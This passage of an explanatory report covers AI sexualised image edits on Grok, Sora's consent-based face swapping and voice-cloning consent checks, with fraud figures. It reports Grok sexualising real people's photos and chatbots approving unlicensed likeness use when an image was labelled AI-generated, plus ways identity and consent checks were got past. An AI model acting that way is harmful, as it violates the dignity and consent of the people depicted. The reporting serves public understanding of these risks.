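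The Times compares this with MrDeepFakes, the largest site for sexual face-swap videos, which hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Those videos took far more effort to make than a bikini edit, and most were probably more explicit.

### Working the CCDH estimate

CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.62 million images that Grok had posted over 11 days. An AI tool marked 12,995 of them as sexualised, and AI-assisted screening followed by a manual check identified 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children. Scaling up gives

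12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million

101 ÷ 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 23,300

The first figure comes to about 190 images a minute. The second rests on very few cases. A random sample would have contained a somewhat different number of such images if CCDH had drawn it again, and for a count of k in a sample of n, the usual 95% margin is about

±1.96 × √(k × (1 − k/n))

The margin on the count of 101 images is about 20 either way, which gives a range of 81 to 121 for the sample and about 19,000 to 28,000 for the total. The margin on the 12,995 images is only about 1%, so the larger total is between 2.97 and 3.03 million.

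However, errors by CCDH's tool add more uncertainty to the 3 million estimate than sampling does. The tool had an F1 score of 95%. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged images that really are sexualised, with recall, the share of sexualised images that the tool flags. If precision and recall were equal, false flags and missed images would cancel out and the total would still be 3 million. If the tool caught every sexualised image but nearly 10% of its flags were wrong, the true total would be about 2.7 million. If all its flags were right but it missed nearly 10% of sexualised images, the total would be about 3.3 million, so the order of magnitude is the same either way.

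Images of children are hard to count because age is hard to judge from a picture. CCDH included only people who were clearly under 18, so it probably left out older teenagers. In Bouchaud's sample from the earlier week, 2% of the images, about 400, showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, but most of these were not sexual. Bouchaud checked them by hand and found 30 that showed girls or young women in bikinis, transparent clothes or the like, which is 0.15% of the sample against CCDH's 0.5%. The two studies used different definitions and covered different weeks, so the gap may not reflect a rise. Bouchaud also reports that some of these pictures began when a teenager posted a photo of herself with a harmless request, such as to appear as a ballerina, and men in the comments then told Grok to sexualise it.

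### What the counts leave out

None of the large totals is a count of victims. CCDH classed an image as sexualised if it showed a realistic person in a sexual pose or situation, in underwear or swimwear, or with sexual fluids. An ordinary beach picture would therefore count, as would Musk's own bikini picture. CCDH collected neither the users' requests nor the original photos, so it could not tell whether Grok had altered a real photo or invented a person from a description, whether the original was already revealing, or whether the person had agreed.

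Bouchaud's 53% figure covers only images made by Grok, and it includes everyone in minimal attire, even people who were already wearing a bikini in the original photo. The Independent overstated this finding when it reported that more than half of all AI-generated images on X were of people "with their clothes digitally removed".

How many of the subjects had consented is hard to establish, but there are some clues. Bouchaud found that 97.5% of replies tagging Grok came from someone other than the original poster. That figure includes replies asking factual questions, and the original poster isn't always the person in the photo. In the February and March cases that Fontana and colleagues confirmed, 96% of the requests described the person pictured as someone other than the requester, although this doesn't prove that the person hadn't consented.

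Some of the people pictured had consented, and their number may have grown as the trend went on. By 9 January, Indicator was reporting that a sizeable part of the visible feed came from adult performers, some of them AI-generated characters, who asked Grok to undress their own pictures to attract attention.

Fontana and colleagues found 3% in February and March, compared with CCDH's 65%, but by then X had restricted Grok's replies, and their study also used a narrower definition. Their data can't show how much of the difference comes from each.

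Fontana and colleagues found that 86% of the confirmed conversations had a single target, and 81% of the people targeted looked feminine. Their model classed 23% of targets as private individuals, but this figure is a rough guess because the model agreed with human judges about a person's public role only 52% of the time. Bouchaud's model recognised a public figure in only 6% of images, which suggests that most of the rest showed ordinary users or minor influencers, although a model that recognises only famous faces would miss people of modest fame.

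All these studies cover what Grok posted on X. People could also use Grok privately through its app and website, and limited evidence suggests that the images there were more explicit. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, though it doesn't explain in its brief how it chose the conversations. Indicator reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse imagery, found that people had used the standalone app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13.

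### ChatGPT and Gemini

Other general chatbots could do this too. WIRED also reported in December 2025 on bikini edits made with ChatGPT and Gemini, in an article that Ding and colleagues cite. The companies' rules were less clear about bikinis than about nudity. Google prohibits sexually explicit content in its image tool, Nano Banana, but a bikini picture usually isn't explicit. OpenAI's policy barred using a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". That is a rule against deception, so it doesn't fit well with a sexualised picture that everyone knows is fake.

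Yet ChatGPT refused to change a real person's clothing into sexualised attire when Bloomberg tried this in early January. Both reports can be accurate, because a filter can stop a plain request and miss a differently worded one, and a bikini may or may not count as sexualised attire depending on the wording. AI Forensics notes that simple, direct requests worked on Grok.

The more obvious difference was that ChatGPT and Gemini returned the pictures privately, whereas Grok's replies were immediately public, as Tom's Guide noted in *Elon Musk's Grok is generating sexualized images of real women on X*. The public replies also drew in more people, since a user who saw one could copy its wording under another photo.

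The same difference makes it hard to compare volumes, because nobody outside OpenAI or Google can count the pictures in private chats. CIR writes that ChatGPT and Nano Banana "have been far less visibly abused at scale" and takes this as evidence that even basic safeguards work, but CIR cannot see abuse in private chats. According to Indicator, one member of a Telegram group that traded Grok deepfakes complained that people making requests under women's posts would ruin things for everyone else, and said it ought to happen in private. Still, ChatGPT refused a plain request in the same week that Grok was fulfilling thousands an hour, so fewer attempts probably succeeded on ChatGPT, though nobody knows how many people tried.

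The companies also responded differently. Brandie Nonnecke, a policy director at the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Bloomberg that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were making "a good-faith effort" to prevent such images, and called xAI "more of a free-for-all". Musk joked along, then put the responsibility on users. As Indicator points out, X's first safety statement dealt with child abuse material, although sexual deepfakes of adults are also illegal in many countries. For the first ten days or so of the surge, the only visible change to the product was that it blocked certain phrases.

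OpenAI planned to allow sexual content through an "adult mode" in ChatGPT in the first quarter of 2026, while keeping its rules on real people's likenesses. xAI had a similar restriction in August 2025, when its spicy mode did not accept photos of real people. But by the end of December, users could get much of the same result by replying to such a photo.

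## How did face swapping become an ordinary feature?

Phones offered face swaps as a joke before anyone used the word "deepfake". In February 2016 the messaging app Snapchat added a filter that swapped the faces of two people in front of the camera, but nobody was likely to mistake the result for real footage. Convincing swaps appeared on Reddit at the end of 2017. By 2025 general AI systems could place a real person in any scene a user described, as realistically as the Reddit videos and with little more effort than the Snapchat filter required.

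### From a forum to a phone

The main Reddit forum had more than 90,000 subscribers, according to Ding and colleagues. When Reddit banned the forum in February 2018, it also rewrote its rules to prohibit "involuntary pornography". Face-swapping software remained available. DeepFaceLab, the best-known program, was free to download from the code-sharing site GitHub, where its page directed users to MrDeepFakes for technical help.

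The software was still hard to use. Cui and colleagues note that MrDeepFakes let its members target only celebrities. By the time the site closed on 4 May 2025, people no longer needed its forum for help with face swapping.

Zao, a Chinese phone app, had already made face swapping easy. It became hugely popular within days of its release at the end of August 2019. Users supplied a selfie, and the app put their face on an actor in a film clip. *Zero-Shot Visual Deepfake Detection* (2025) lists Zao as a one-tap app that took eight seconds, compared with five for Reface, a similar app for short videos and animated images. Public complaints about Zao were mostly about privacy, because its first terms of service gave the company permanent rights over users' pictures.

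Zao's users chose from clips that the company had prepared. They could put a colleague's face into a film without asking, but not into pornography. A general video model generates whatever scene the user describes, so its developer has to control either the scenes or the faces.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, estimates that ChatGPT's image generator brought in 100 million new users in the week after its release in March 2025, and attributes this to people's love of making pictures of themselves, their friends and their families. OpenAI had been more careful with its video generator, Sora. When it released Sora in December 2024, it let only a small group of testers use real people's likenesses.

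### How Sora asked for consent

On 30 September 2025 OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that makes video with matching sound, and a social app called Sora for sharing the videos. Meta had announced Vibes, its own app for sharing AI videos, a week earlier (Axios, *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos*, 2025). Sora was the first large attempt to build consent into face swapping.

OpenAI began by limiting the uploads that face swapping usually relies on. In its *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), which describes the model's risks and protections, the company said it would restrict photos showing realistic people, accept no videos, and block requests for public figures. A real person was supposed to appear only through a "cameo" they had recorded themselves.

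To enrol, a user followed instructions while the app recorded their face and voice once. The recording gave the model their likeness and served as a liveness check, a test that the person being enrolled was really in front of the camera. The user then chose who could put them in videos: only themselves, people they approved, friends, or everyone. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Sora 2 is here*, promised control "end-to-end". Users could see every video that contained their cameo, including other users' unpublished drafts, and could delete a video or withdraw access at any time.

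Content filters formed a second layer of protection. To test them, OpenAI collected thousands of prompts written to defeat its protections, ran them through a version of the model that complied with everything, and measured how much of the harmful output the filters caught. They caught 98.4% of sexual videos that used a real person's likeness and wrongly blocked 2.4% of harmless ones. Other filters check the prompt before the model makes anything.

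The other categories in the test were sexual content without a likeness, self-harm, violence, political persuasion and extremism. OpenAI gave no score for how often Sora depicted people who had never enrolled, though its promise not to do so was the one that mattered most to people who stayed off the app.

Developers who built Sora 2 into their own products got a stricter version. According to *Sora 2 API*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, it would not generate real people and rejected any uploaded image containing a human face.

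### What went wrong

Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, defeated the identity check within 24 hours. Ostrovsky (2025), in *OpenAI's Sora Underscores the Growing Threat of Deepfakes*, reports that the company's researchers used public footage of chief executives and entertainers and successfully impersonated everyone they tried to. OpenAI replied that the researchers had "built a sophisticated deepfake system", while Reality Defender's chief executive said that "any smart 10th grader" could work out the tools. Reality Defender profits from alarm about deepfakes, but the two sides disagreed only about how hard the check was to defeat. An impostor who passed it could then use the consent system to decide who else used the stolen face.

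The actor Bryan Cranston never enrolled, yet users generated his face and voice during the first weeks. He took the matter to the American actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails*. In a joint statement with Cranston, SAG-AFTRA and several talent agencies on 20 October, OpenAI expressed regret for these "unintentional generations" and said it had strengthened its protections (SAG-AFTRA, 2025). Blocking photo uploads protects famous people less than private ones, because public training data probably includes many images of a well-known actor and a user may need only a description to generate his likeness.

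Other people regretted enrolling. The four settings controlled who could use a cameo but not what they could do with it. CCStartup, reposting a news report, notes that anyone who had opened their cameo to the whole app could be shown doing almost anything. The Verge's *Sora is showing us how broken deepfake detection is* reports that some people's likenesses shouted racial slurs or appeared in material for fetish accounts. OpenAI responded with finer controls, and by the following March users could turn on a stricter set that limited embarrassing situations and major changes to their appearance.

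Open access suited some celebrities. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, a University of Miami law review article, recounts that the boxer and influencer Jake Paul let everyone use his face and called himself the first celebrity to do so, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced plans to make money from cameos. The musician Grimes had already offered in 2023 to split royalties equally with anyone who made a successful song with her AI voice, according to Scientific American. Paul gains from almost any kind of attention, unlike an ordinary user whose friends-of-friends have put her in a humiliating video.

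Users could also generate videos of dead people, who could not enrol. Fortune (2025) reported that AI-generated videos of Martin Luther King Jr. using racist language had spread, and that his daughter Bernice King objected to the "demeaning" use of his image. In mid-October OpenAI paused depictions of him at the request of his estate. *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* (2025), in a University of North Carolina law journal, reports that users had also made controversial videos of the actor Robin Williams.

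OpenAI defended depictions of historical figures on free speech grounds but accepted that families "should ultimately have control", according to Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr*. Other estates could also ask for a block. OpenAI required living people to agree before their faces could be used, but a dead person's face was available until someone noticed the videos and complained. The King family had an organised estate and press attention, which most families lack.

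### A promise in place of a recording

In late October OpenAI extended cameos to pets and objects, each with its own permissions. Cameo, which sells personal video messages from celebrities, had just filed a trademark suit over the name, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Brings Character Cameos to Sora*. OpenAI later renamed the whole feature "characters".

A much bigger change had come by 23 March 2026. According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), users could now upload photos of family and friends and turn them into videos if they attested that the people shown had agreed. At launch, the person pictured had to give evidence of consent in front of a camera, but now the uploader's word was enough. A malicious user can lie without consequence unless the company checks the claim or someone complains.

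To compensate, OpenAI applied stricter content limits to these videos than to characters, and even stricter ones to photos of children and people who looked young. Every shared video carried a watermark. But OpenAI described the right to view and delete other people's drafts only for characters, so someone whose acquaintance had uploaded her photo might never learn that the video existed.

On 24 March, soon after the new rule was introduced, OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora. According to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), the company wanted to concentrate staff and computing power on other products when every leading AI company was short of processors. AP (2026) noted that the app had alarmed Hollywood, but OpenAI did not give that as its reason. OpenAI also dropped plans to put video generation into ChatGPT and began winding down a $1 billion deal with Disney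 (Field, 2026, *Why OpenAI killed Sora*).

Sora's website and app stopped working on 26 April. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September as the end date for the developer version. The app had reached a million downloads in under five days and lasted less than seven months. Since OpenAI closed it to save computing power, the closure is weak evidence about whether asking for consent works. The early failures are better evidence, and most of them came from gaps around the consent system. The identity check accepted fakes, the model could draw famous faces without an upload, and there was no equivalent of enrolment for the dead.

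### What other general systems ask

Few other popular tools had requirements as strict as Sora's. OpenAI itself was looser with ChatGPT, whose image generator would work from an ordinary photo of a person.

| System | Could a user supply someone else's photo? | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Sora, September 2025 | No | The person had to record their own face and voice |
| Sora, March 2026 | Yes | The uploader attested consent; strict content filters |
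| ChatGPT images, winter 2025-26 | Yes | Rules against deceptive likenesses; refusal of some sexualised edits |
| Google's Gemini, winter 2025-26 | Yes | Rules against sexually explicit content |
| Grok on X, late December 2025 | Yes, any picture posted on X | Refusal of full nudity and a few blocked phrases |

ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok mainly checked what a picture showed. This makes sense for a family photo, because asking every wedding guest to record a cameo would be impractical. But it gives little protection against a fully clothed fake, such as a doctor appearing to recommend a diet pill, because the picture may contain nothing a filter would flag as harmful. Whether the fake is acceptable depends on whether the doctor agreed to it, which the picture doesn't show.

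A system can take a person's consent into account if someone supplies that information. Ren (2026), in *Consent as Continuing Governance*, tested the chat versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Qwen and Kimi with pictures of the researcher. Each request came from a fictional company that wanted to use the picture, usually to advertise a skincare product, and included a record showing whether the person had agreed. When the prompt stated a rule requiring valid permission, the systems allowed none of 540 unauthorised requests in the main experiment. Without the rule, they wrote the advertising brief and caption in 12 of 75 unauthorised cases. ChatGPT accounted for nine of the 12, and each time it added a warning about the licence. No system went ahead when the person had refused or withdrawn permission.

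Labelling a picture as AI-generated made the systems more likely to approve its use without a licence. Ren used ChatGPT to make a new portrait from a real photograph, then supplied a record that described the portrait as AI-generated. Even when the rule was stated and no licence was on file, the systems approved the advert in 5 of 15 runs, or 8 of 15 when the record also named the company as the file's copyright owner. The reason given was that an AI-generated picture did not show a real person, although the portrait was a recognisable likeness of one. The systems never approved the same request for the original photograph. This is awkward for regulators who want AI-generated images to carry labels, because a label meant to warn viewers could lead an automated reviewer to approve an image without anyone's permission.

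The experiment used one face and a handful of pictures, so it shows that the mistake happens but not how often. The systems made decisions and wrote text, but none had to generate the advert itself. Ren, the researcher, is involved in a commercial project on licensed AI likenesses and so has a stake in better permission systems.

Video platforms can also look for fakes after they are posted. In October 2025 YouTube began offering likeness detection to creators in its partner programme. A creator submits an identity document and a video of their face, and YouTube shows them uploads that appear to include that face so they can request removal. Unlike controls inside Sora, the tool can find fakes made with any program. But it covers only people who have enrolled and videos already uploaded to YouTube.

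### Fraud and live impersonation

Most of the well-known trouble on Sora concerned reputation and dignity. Fraudsters who want money need different tools, because Sora's ten-second clips were no use to someone who has to answer questions live. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026), a study of defences against live face swaps, describes how an attacker can turn a single public photo into a moving face and feed it into a video call as though it came from a webcam.

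The study tested two specialist programs, DeepFaceLive and FaceFusion, in 108 live sessions with six people who impersonated 24 others. A real-time swap may break down on an unusual pose, so a common defence is to ask the caller to turn their head, change expression or cover part of their face. The study found that some of these challenges gave little or no benefit, so a bank that picks the wrong one may be falsely confident that a caller is genuine.

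In the most famous case, an employee in Hong Kong authorised a transfer of $25 million in early 2024 after a video call with a fake chief financial officer. Police believed that the thieves had prepared the footage in advance from public videos, so the call may not have involved live face swapping. A general platform that makes convincing clips of a named executive could therefore supply footage for a similar call, even though it could not hold the conversation.

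Official statistics don't show how much fraud depends on swapped faces. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *This Month in Generative AI* (2025) cites an FBI total of more than 4.2 million fraud reports since 2020, with losses above $50.5 billion, and says that deepfake scams make up a growing portion. The total covers fraud of every kind, including cases without AI, and doesn't show whether the fraudsters who did use AI had a specialist program or a general one.

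## How did voice cloning become an ordinary feature?

Start-ups sold voice cloning years before general AI services offered it. Cloned voices can be used for phone fraud, but most of the early customers were podcasters, audiobook producers and film studios with lawful uses. OpenAI built a cloning model in 2022 but did not release it to the public. When OpenAI, Google and xAI later began selling cloned voices, they usually asked for evidence that the speaker had agreed. They generally did not require this for their image tools.

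### The start-ups and the fake president

In 2017 Lyrebird, a start-up in Montreal, announced that it could copy a voice from one minute of recordings, and published imitations of Donald Trump, Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton to prove it. Descript, which makes audio-editing software, bought the company in 2019 so that podcasters could correct a misspoken word by typing the right one. The voice company ElevenLabs opened a public test of its service in January 2023. Within days, users of 4chan had made celebrities' voices read out racist abuse, and ElevenLabs limited cloning to paying customers. A payment card may help a company trace a user, but it doesn't show whether the person being copied agreed.

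On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received an automated call in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice. It told them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for one of Biden's rivals, had ordered the call. Paul Carpenter, a magician from New Orleans, told NBC News that he had made the recording with ElevenLabs in under 20 minutes for $1. The following month the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American phone networks, banned AI-generated voices in such calls, as Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine* notes.

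Investigators rarely learn as much about a cloned voice as they did in this case, because a call to one frightened parent usually leaves no recording and no witness. Here, thousands of people received the same message, some saved it, and audio specialists could examine a copy for traces of the software. Carpenter also came forward.

### OpenAI holds back

Two months after the Biden call, OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) introduced Voice Engine, a small model that could copy a speaker's voice from 15 seconds of audio. OpenAI had developed it in late 2022 and was already using it for ChatGPT's preset voices. It let a few partners try the copying feature but decided not to release it widely. An OpenAI product staff member told TechCrunch that the company first wanted to understand "where this tech is dangerous".

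OpenAI required its partners to get explicit consent from each speaker and tell listeners that the voice was synthetic. The partners could not let their own users create voices. OpenAI also added a watermark, a hidden signal that identifies the source, to the audio and monitored how the partners used the model. One partner, the video company HeyGen, translated its customers' videos while keeping their voices. Doctors at Lifespan, an American health system, used a school project video to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour.

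OpenAI said any wide release should have a check that the original speaker was knowingly adding their voice, and a "no-go voice list" to stop users copying prominent people. It also urged banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity, whether or not Voice Engine ever came out.

OpenAI's holding the model back did little to limit the supply of cloned voices, since anyone could already buy one from ElevenLabs or several of its competitors. But it kept cloning out of ChatGPT, which had far more users than any of those companies, and gave OpenAI time to build a consent check before it had customers who would object to one.

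### What the general services offer now

OpenAI still limits who can copy a voice. According to its instructions for developers, any customer of its programming interface can create a new voice from a written description, such as a calm adult with a mid-range pitch, but only "eligible customers" who go through the sales team can copy a voice from a recording. OpenAI presents the feature as a way to give an organisation's customer service a recognisable brand voice.

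In 2025, customers had to request access to Google's voice cloning service, according to Google Cloud at the time. On 23 September 2026, Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS, a text-to-speech model that can copy a speaker's voice from 30 seconds of audio (Constantin, 2026, *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them*). Developers can use it through Google AI Studio, a website for trying out Google's models, or build it into their own products. Each project can store up to 200 voices, and Google deletes any that nobody has used for a year, according to its *Text-to-speech generation (TTS)*.

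xAI launched its cloning feature in about May 2026, and The Decoder reported that a minute of speech was enough to produce a usable voice in under two minutes. Microsoft sells copied voices to businesses that it has approved. Speechify, which began as an app for reading text aloud, sells cloning only on its paid plans, according to Speechify's *Voice cloning consent*.

| Service | Who can copy a voice | Evidence of consent |
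|---|---|---|
| OpenAI developer services | Eligible customers | A set sentence, read aloud and matched to the sample |
| Google developer services | Developers | Spoken consent, matched to the sample |
| xAI console | Users in the United States, except Illinois | A phrase read live, matched to the recording |
| xAI Enterprise interface | Companies with an Enterprise contract | None in the published instructions |
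| Microsoft custom voices | Approved businesses | A statement naming the speaker and the company |
| Speechify | Paying customers | Changing from a name and email address to a new phrase for each voice |

Voice cloning has also begun to reach consumers inside larger products. In June 2026 Google extended Avatar, a feature that makes videos with a user's own face and voice, to more paying subscribers of its Gemini app. *Google's wild Gemini tool that creates a talking, moving AI clone* (Sharma, 2026) describes a setup similar to the one for Sora's cameos, in which an adult user faces the camera, turns their head from side to side and reads out random numbers. The new speech models are also reaching Google Vids, a video editor, according to *Gemini can now clone your voice and perform scripts like an actor* (Keverenge, 2026).

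Translation has also made copied voices more common. In 2025 Google began offering translation in Meet video calls that imitates the speaker's voice, and Microsoft has developed a similar feature for Teams. Meta dubs creators' short videos into other languages using the creators' own voices. Consent is simpler here because users are having their own voices copied, and the copy only translates what they have just said. But people who often hear a colleague's slightly artificial voice at work may become less suspicious of a similar voice on the phone.

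For software developers, a copied voice is now a standard component. LiveKit, which supplies tools for building voice assistants, sends one uploaded sample to several cloning companies at once. If one company's service fails during a call, another continues in nearly the same voice. This is useful for a dental practice with an automated receptionist, but one call can then contain speech from more than one company's model.

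### How the consent checks work

The weakest check is a box that users tick to confirm they have the right to copy the voice in a recording they upload. This may make a careless user think twice, and it gives the company a reason to close the account of someone who lied, but it doesn't stop anyone who is prepared to lie. The promise that OpenAI accepted for uploaded photos in Sora's last weeks had the same weakness.

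A spoken statement is harder to fake. OpenAI has the speaker record one of 16 set sentences, each in a different language. The English one begins "I am the owner of this voice and I consent", and the check fails if the wording changes. The customer then supplies a separate sample, which OpenAI rejects if the two voices don't match. Google Cloud's *Chirp 3* shows that Google used almost the same sentence in its earlier service.

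Companies usually compare voices by turning each recording into a list of numbers, as Google's 2018 cloning system did. If the lists are a and b, the system accepts the match when

(a · b) ÷ (‖a‖ ‖b‖) ≥ τ

The left side is cosine similarity, the measure Ren and colleagues used for faces, and τ is a threshold the company chooses. If τ is too high, the check rejects a genuine speaker who has a cold or a poor microphone, and if it is too low, the check accepts someone who only sounds similar.

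The set sentence stops a user who has only a clip from the target's TikTok account, because the target never said those words. But a recording of the sentence can be reused. OpenAI allows this when the same actor makes several attempts at a voice, and a dishonest customer could try it after the actor has stopped working with them. Microsoft's statement names the speaker and the company that will use the voice, which makes the recording harder for another company to reuse. Microsoft also compares the consent recording with the training recordings to check that the speaker is the same.

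Speechify's new check has the speaker read aloud a phrase that works only once and, according to Speechify, expires quickly. The customer's software gets the phrase by sending Speechify the speaker's full name. Speechify transcribes the recording, checks the words against the phrase and the voice against the sample, and keeps the recording as evidence. An old recording won't work because the speaker could not have known the phrase when making it.

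*Voice Cloning with Consent* proposes a stricter version, in which a language model writes two new sentences for the speaker to record in each session. One gives consent and names the cloning model, and the other is an everyday remark that adds a wider range of sounds. The system copies the voice from that recording, so nobody can supply a separate sample.

xAI's system transcribes a phrase as the speaker reads it aloud, then compares the voice with the longer recording. In its announcement, *Custom Voices*, xAI promises that users can't copy someone else's voice or work from an old recording. But the developer version of *Custom Voices*, updated in October 2026, describes a second method, in which a company with an Enterprise contract uploads an audio file, and the instructions include no consent recording. xAI may rely on its contracts with those customers, but the promise in its announcement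 appears to cover only the console. xAI doesn't explain why it excludes Illinois, but a likely reason is the state's strict law on biometric data, which covers voiceprints.

Requiring a live reading also excludes some people who have a strong reason to clone their voice. xAI lists people who have lost the ability to speak among its intended users, but they can't read out a phrase, and often their only usable samples are old recordings. The patient at Lifespan would have had the same problem. To help such patients, a service needs to make an exception, perhaps with a hospital vouching for them, and fraudsters might try to use it too.

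A list of blocked voices works without anyone's cooperation. The company stores voice profiles of prominent people and rejects any new voice that is too close to one of them. Such a list could have stopped the Biden recording even though the user was willing to lie. ElevenLabs began blocking copies of some leading politicians' voices in the months after the call. But a list can't protect a private person unless the company has a profile of that person's voice. OpenAI called for such a list in 2024. Its current instructions forbid requests to imitate a named person but don't mention a list.

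### What Consumer Reports found

The American consumer organisation Consumer Reports tested these protections in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, published in March 2025. It covered specialist products from Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. Investigators tried to clone a Consumer Reports employee's voice with each product, using existing audio (IT Brew, 2025).

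ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify asked users only to tick a box or make a similar promise. Resemble AI required the user to record in real time, but the investigators got past this by playing the audio from a computer, according to NBC Miami. Descript required a spoken consent statement. The investigators considered this the best protection of the six, but a user could get around it by having a clone made with another service read the statement. Claburn reports that Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript asked only for a name and an email address to create an account.

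The test used one person's voice and did not measure how often customers misuse the products. Neither limitation weakens the main finding, because a service that accepts a ticked box from an investigator will accept one from anyone. The Descript result points to a wider weakness in checks that match two recordings. They can show that the voices are alike, but a good clone is designed to sound like its target. As long as one service will copy a voice without consent, a user can use that copy to pass a stricter service's check. Someone who already has a convincing copy has little reason to make the extra effort unless the second service sounds better or responds faster. Consent checks therefore probably do more to keep casual users out than to stop organised fraudsters.

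Speechify has since begun using its single-use phrases in place of the promise that Consumer Reports criticised. Some customers still use the old method, and the company has said it will announce a date for switching it off. Consumer Reports did not test OpenAI, Google or xAI, so the evidence that their checks work comes mainly from the companies themselves.

### Models with no company in between

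Anyone who runs an open-weight speech model on their own computer faces no consent check. In 2023 Coqui, a small German company, released XTTS, which could copy a voice from about six seconds of audio. Coqui closed in early 2024, but people kept downloading and using the model. In 2025 Resemble AI, one of the companies that Consumer Reports tested, released an open model called Chatterbox. It watermarks everything it generates, but a user with the code can remove that step. The session-by-session sentences in *Voice Cloning with Consent* have the same limit, since they apply only on websites that require them.

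In August 2025 Microsoft released VibeVoice, an open model that could generate up to 90 minutes of conversation among four speakers. In early September it removed the speech-generation code from its public page, saying people had used the tool in ways inconsistent with its stated purpose. By then others had made copies, which they continued to share. OpenAI, by contrast, could change its mind about Voice Engine at any time because the model had never left its servers.

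Open models still require some technical skill, and they may sound less convincing than the best commercial services. But a fraudster doesn't need audiobook quality, because a phone line removes much of the detail that would expose a clone, and a caller who claims to be in trouble can keep the conversation short.

### What the fraud figures show

In the summer of 2025, Sharon Brightwell, a retired woman in Dover, Florida, answered the phone and heard what sounded like her daughter April, crying. The voice said she had hit a pregnant woman while texting and driving. A man who claimed to be April's lawyer then asked for $15,000 in cash for bail, and Brightwell gave it to a courier within the hour. *The Three-Second Theft* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes her case. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026), published in October 2026, describes a similar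 call.

In April 2026 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects reports of online crime from the American public, counted AI-enabled fraud separately for the first time in its 26 years of annual reports. It had received more than 22,000 complaints that mentioned AI (Huffman, 2026, *AI is making financial scams harder to spot*), with losses of about $900 million (Sohail, 2026, *Scammers Are Weaponizing AI For Their Nefarious Goals*). Investment scams accounted for more than $632 million of the 2025 losses (Chowdhury, 2026, *AI investment scams cost Americans $632 million*).

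These figures leave about $270 million for every other type of AI-related fraud, including fake emergencies, romance scams and false invoices. Calls like the one to Brightwell can therefore account for only a minority of the reported losses. The investment scams may also have used cloned voices, for instance in fake celebrity endorsements, so losses from all voice-cloning fraud could exceed $270 million.

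The count depends on what victims wrote. Some never realised that a voice was synthetic and would not have mentioned AI. Others may have blamed AI when the caller was an accomplice sobbing into a bad line, a trick that fraudsters used on grandparents long before voice cloning existed. In a case like Brightwell's, where the public account mentions no recording, an outsider can't tell whether the voice was cloned. Many victims are also too embarrassed to report a loss.

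A victim who hears a cloned voice on the phone can't tell whether the caller made it with ElevenLabs, Gemini or a downloaded copy of XTTS, so even a perfect count of cloned voices would not show which tools produced them. The official figures show that people connect AI with large losses, but not whether adding cloning to general services has increased those losses or whether consent checks have reduced them.

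Listening experiments suggest that voice clones can deceive people. In 2023 Kimberly Mai and colleagues at University College London played real and synthetic speech to 529 people, who recognised the synthetic clips 73% of the time. In 2025 Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid tested newer clones. Listeners judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time, and identified an AI voice as artificial only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The studies used different recordings and questions, so the lower score in 2025 is only weak evidence that clones improved.

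Neither experiment reproduces a call from a relative. The volunteers were calm and knew that some clips might be fake, which should have helped them spot the fakes. But they were listening to strangers, and a mother knows her daughter's voice far better. A marketing professor who studies voice and persuasion, quoted in Arshad's article, argues that a familiar voice lowers people's defences. If so, knowing the voice might make a mother more likely to believe a good copy.

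### Why voices took a different route from undressing

General AI services added voice cloning deliberately, as a feature to sell, whereas general image models became able to undress people without anyone planning it. Because the services planned voice cloning, they could require proof of consent before copying a voice. Consent is also easier to collect for a voice than for a group photo, because a clone copies one person, who can give it by reading a sentence aloud.

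xAI treated the two very differently. Only a few months after Grok would edit any picture on X, the company required people who used its console to read out a phrase before it would copy a voice. Asking for evidence of consent was evidently possible for xAI when it chose to do so, although a strict rule for photos would have made ordinary editing much more cumbersome.

Content filters are less useful for voices than for images. A request for a sexualised picture usually contains some clue, even if only a mention of a bikini, but "Mum, I've had an accident" could be a line from a scam call or a radio play. Google's speech model can sob, gasp or whimper at chosen points in a script, and it can produce audio in the formats that telephone networks use. These features are useful to audiobook producers and call centres, but they would also help someone fake an emergency.

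The provider doesn't see the crime either, because it generates a short clip or one side of a conversation, which the customer plays to someone else over the phone. Grok, by contrast, posted its edits in public. Google watermarks every clip and attaches a record of origin to copied voices, but that record is stored in the file and isn't sent over a phone call. The watermark would help only if it survived the call and the victim's phone or network checked for it.

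Much of the practical advice is therefore for families. Arshad's expert recommends a safe word that a caller in trouble would have to give. Huffman suggests hanging up and calling the person yourself. Both methods work against a clone from any service or downloaded model, and against a human impostor. Brightwell reached the real April, who had been at work all morning, only after handing over the money.

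## Have the dedicated apps gone away, and has the harm grown?

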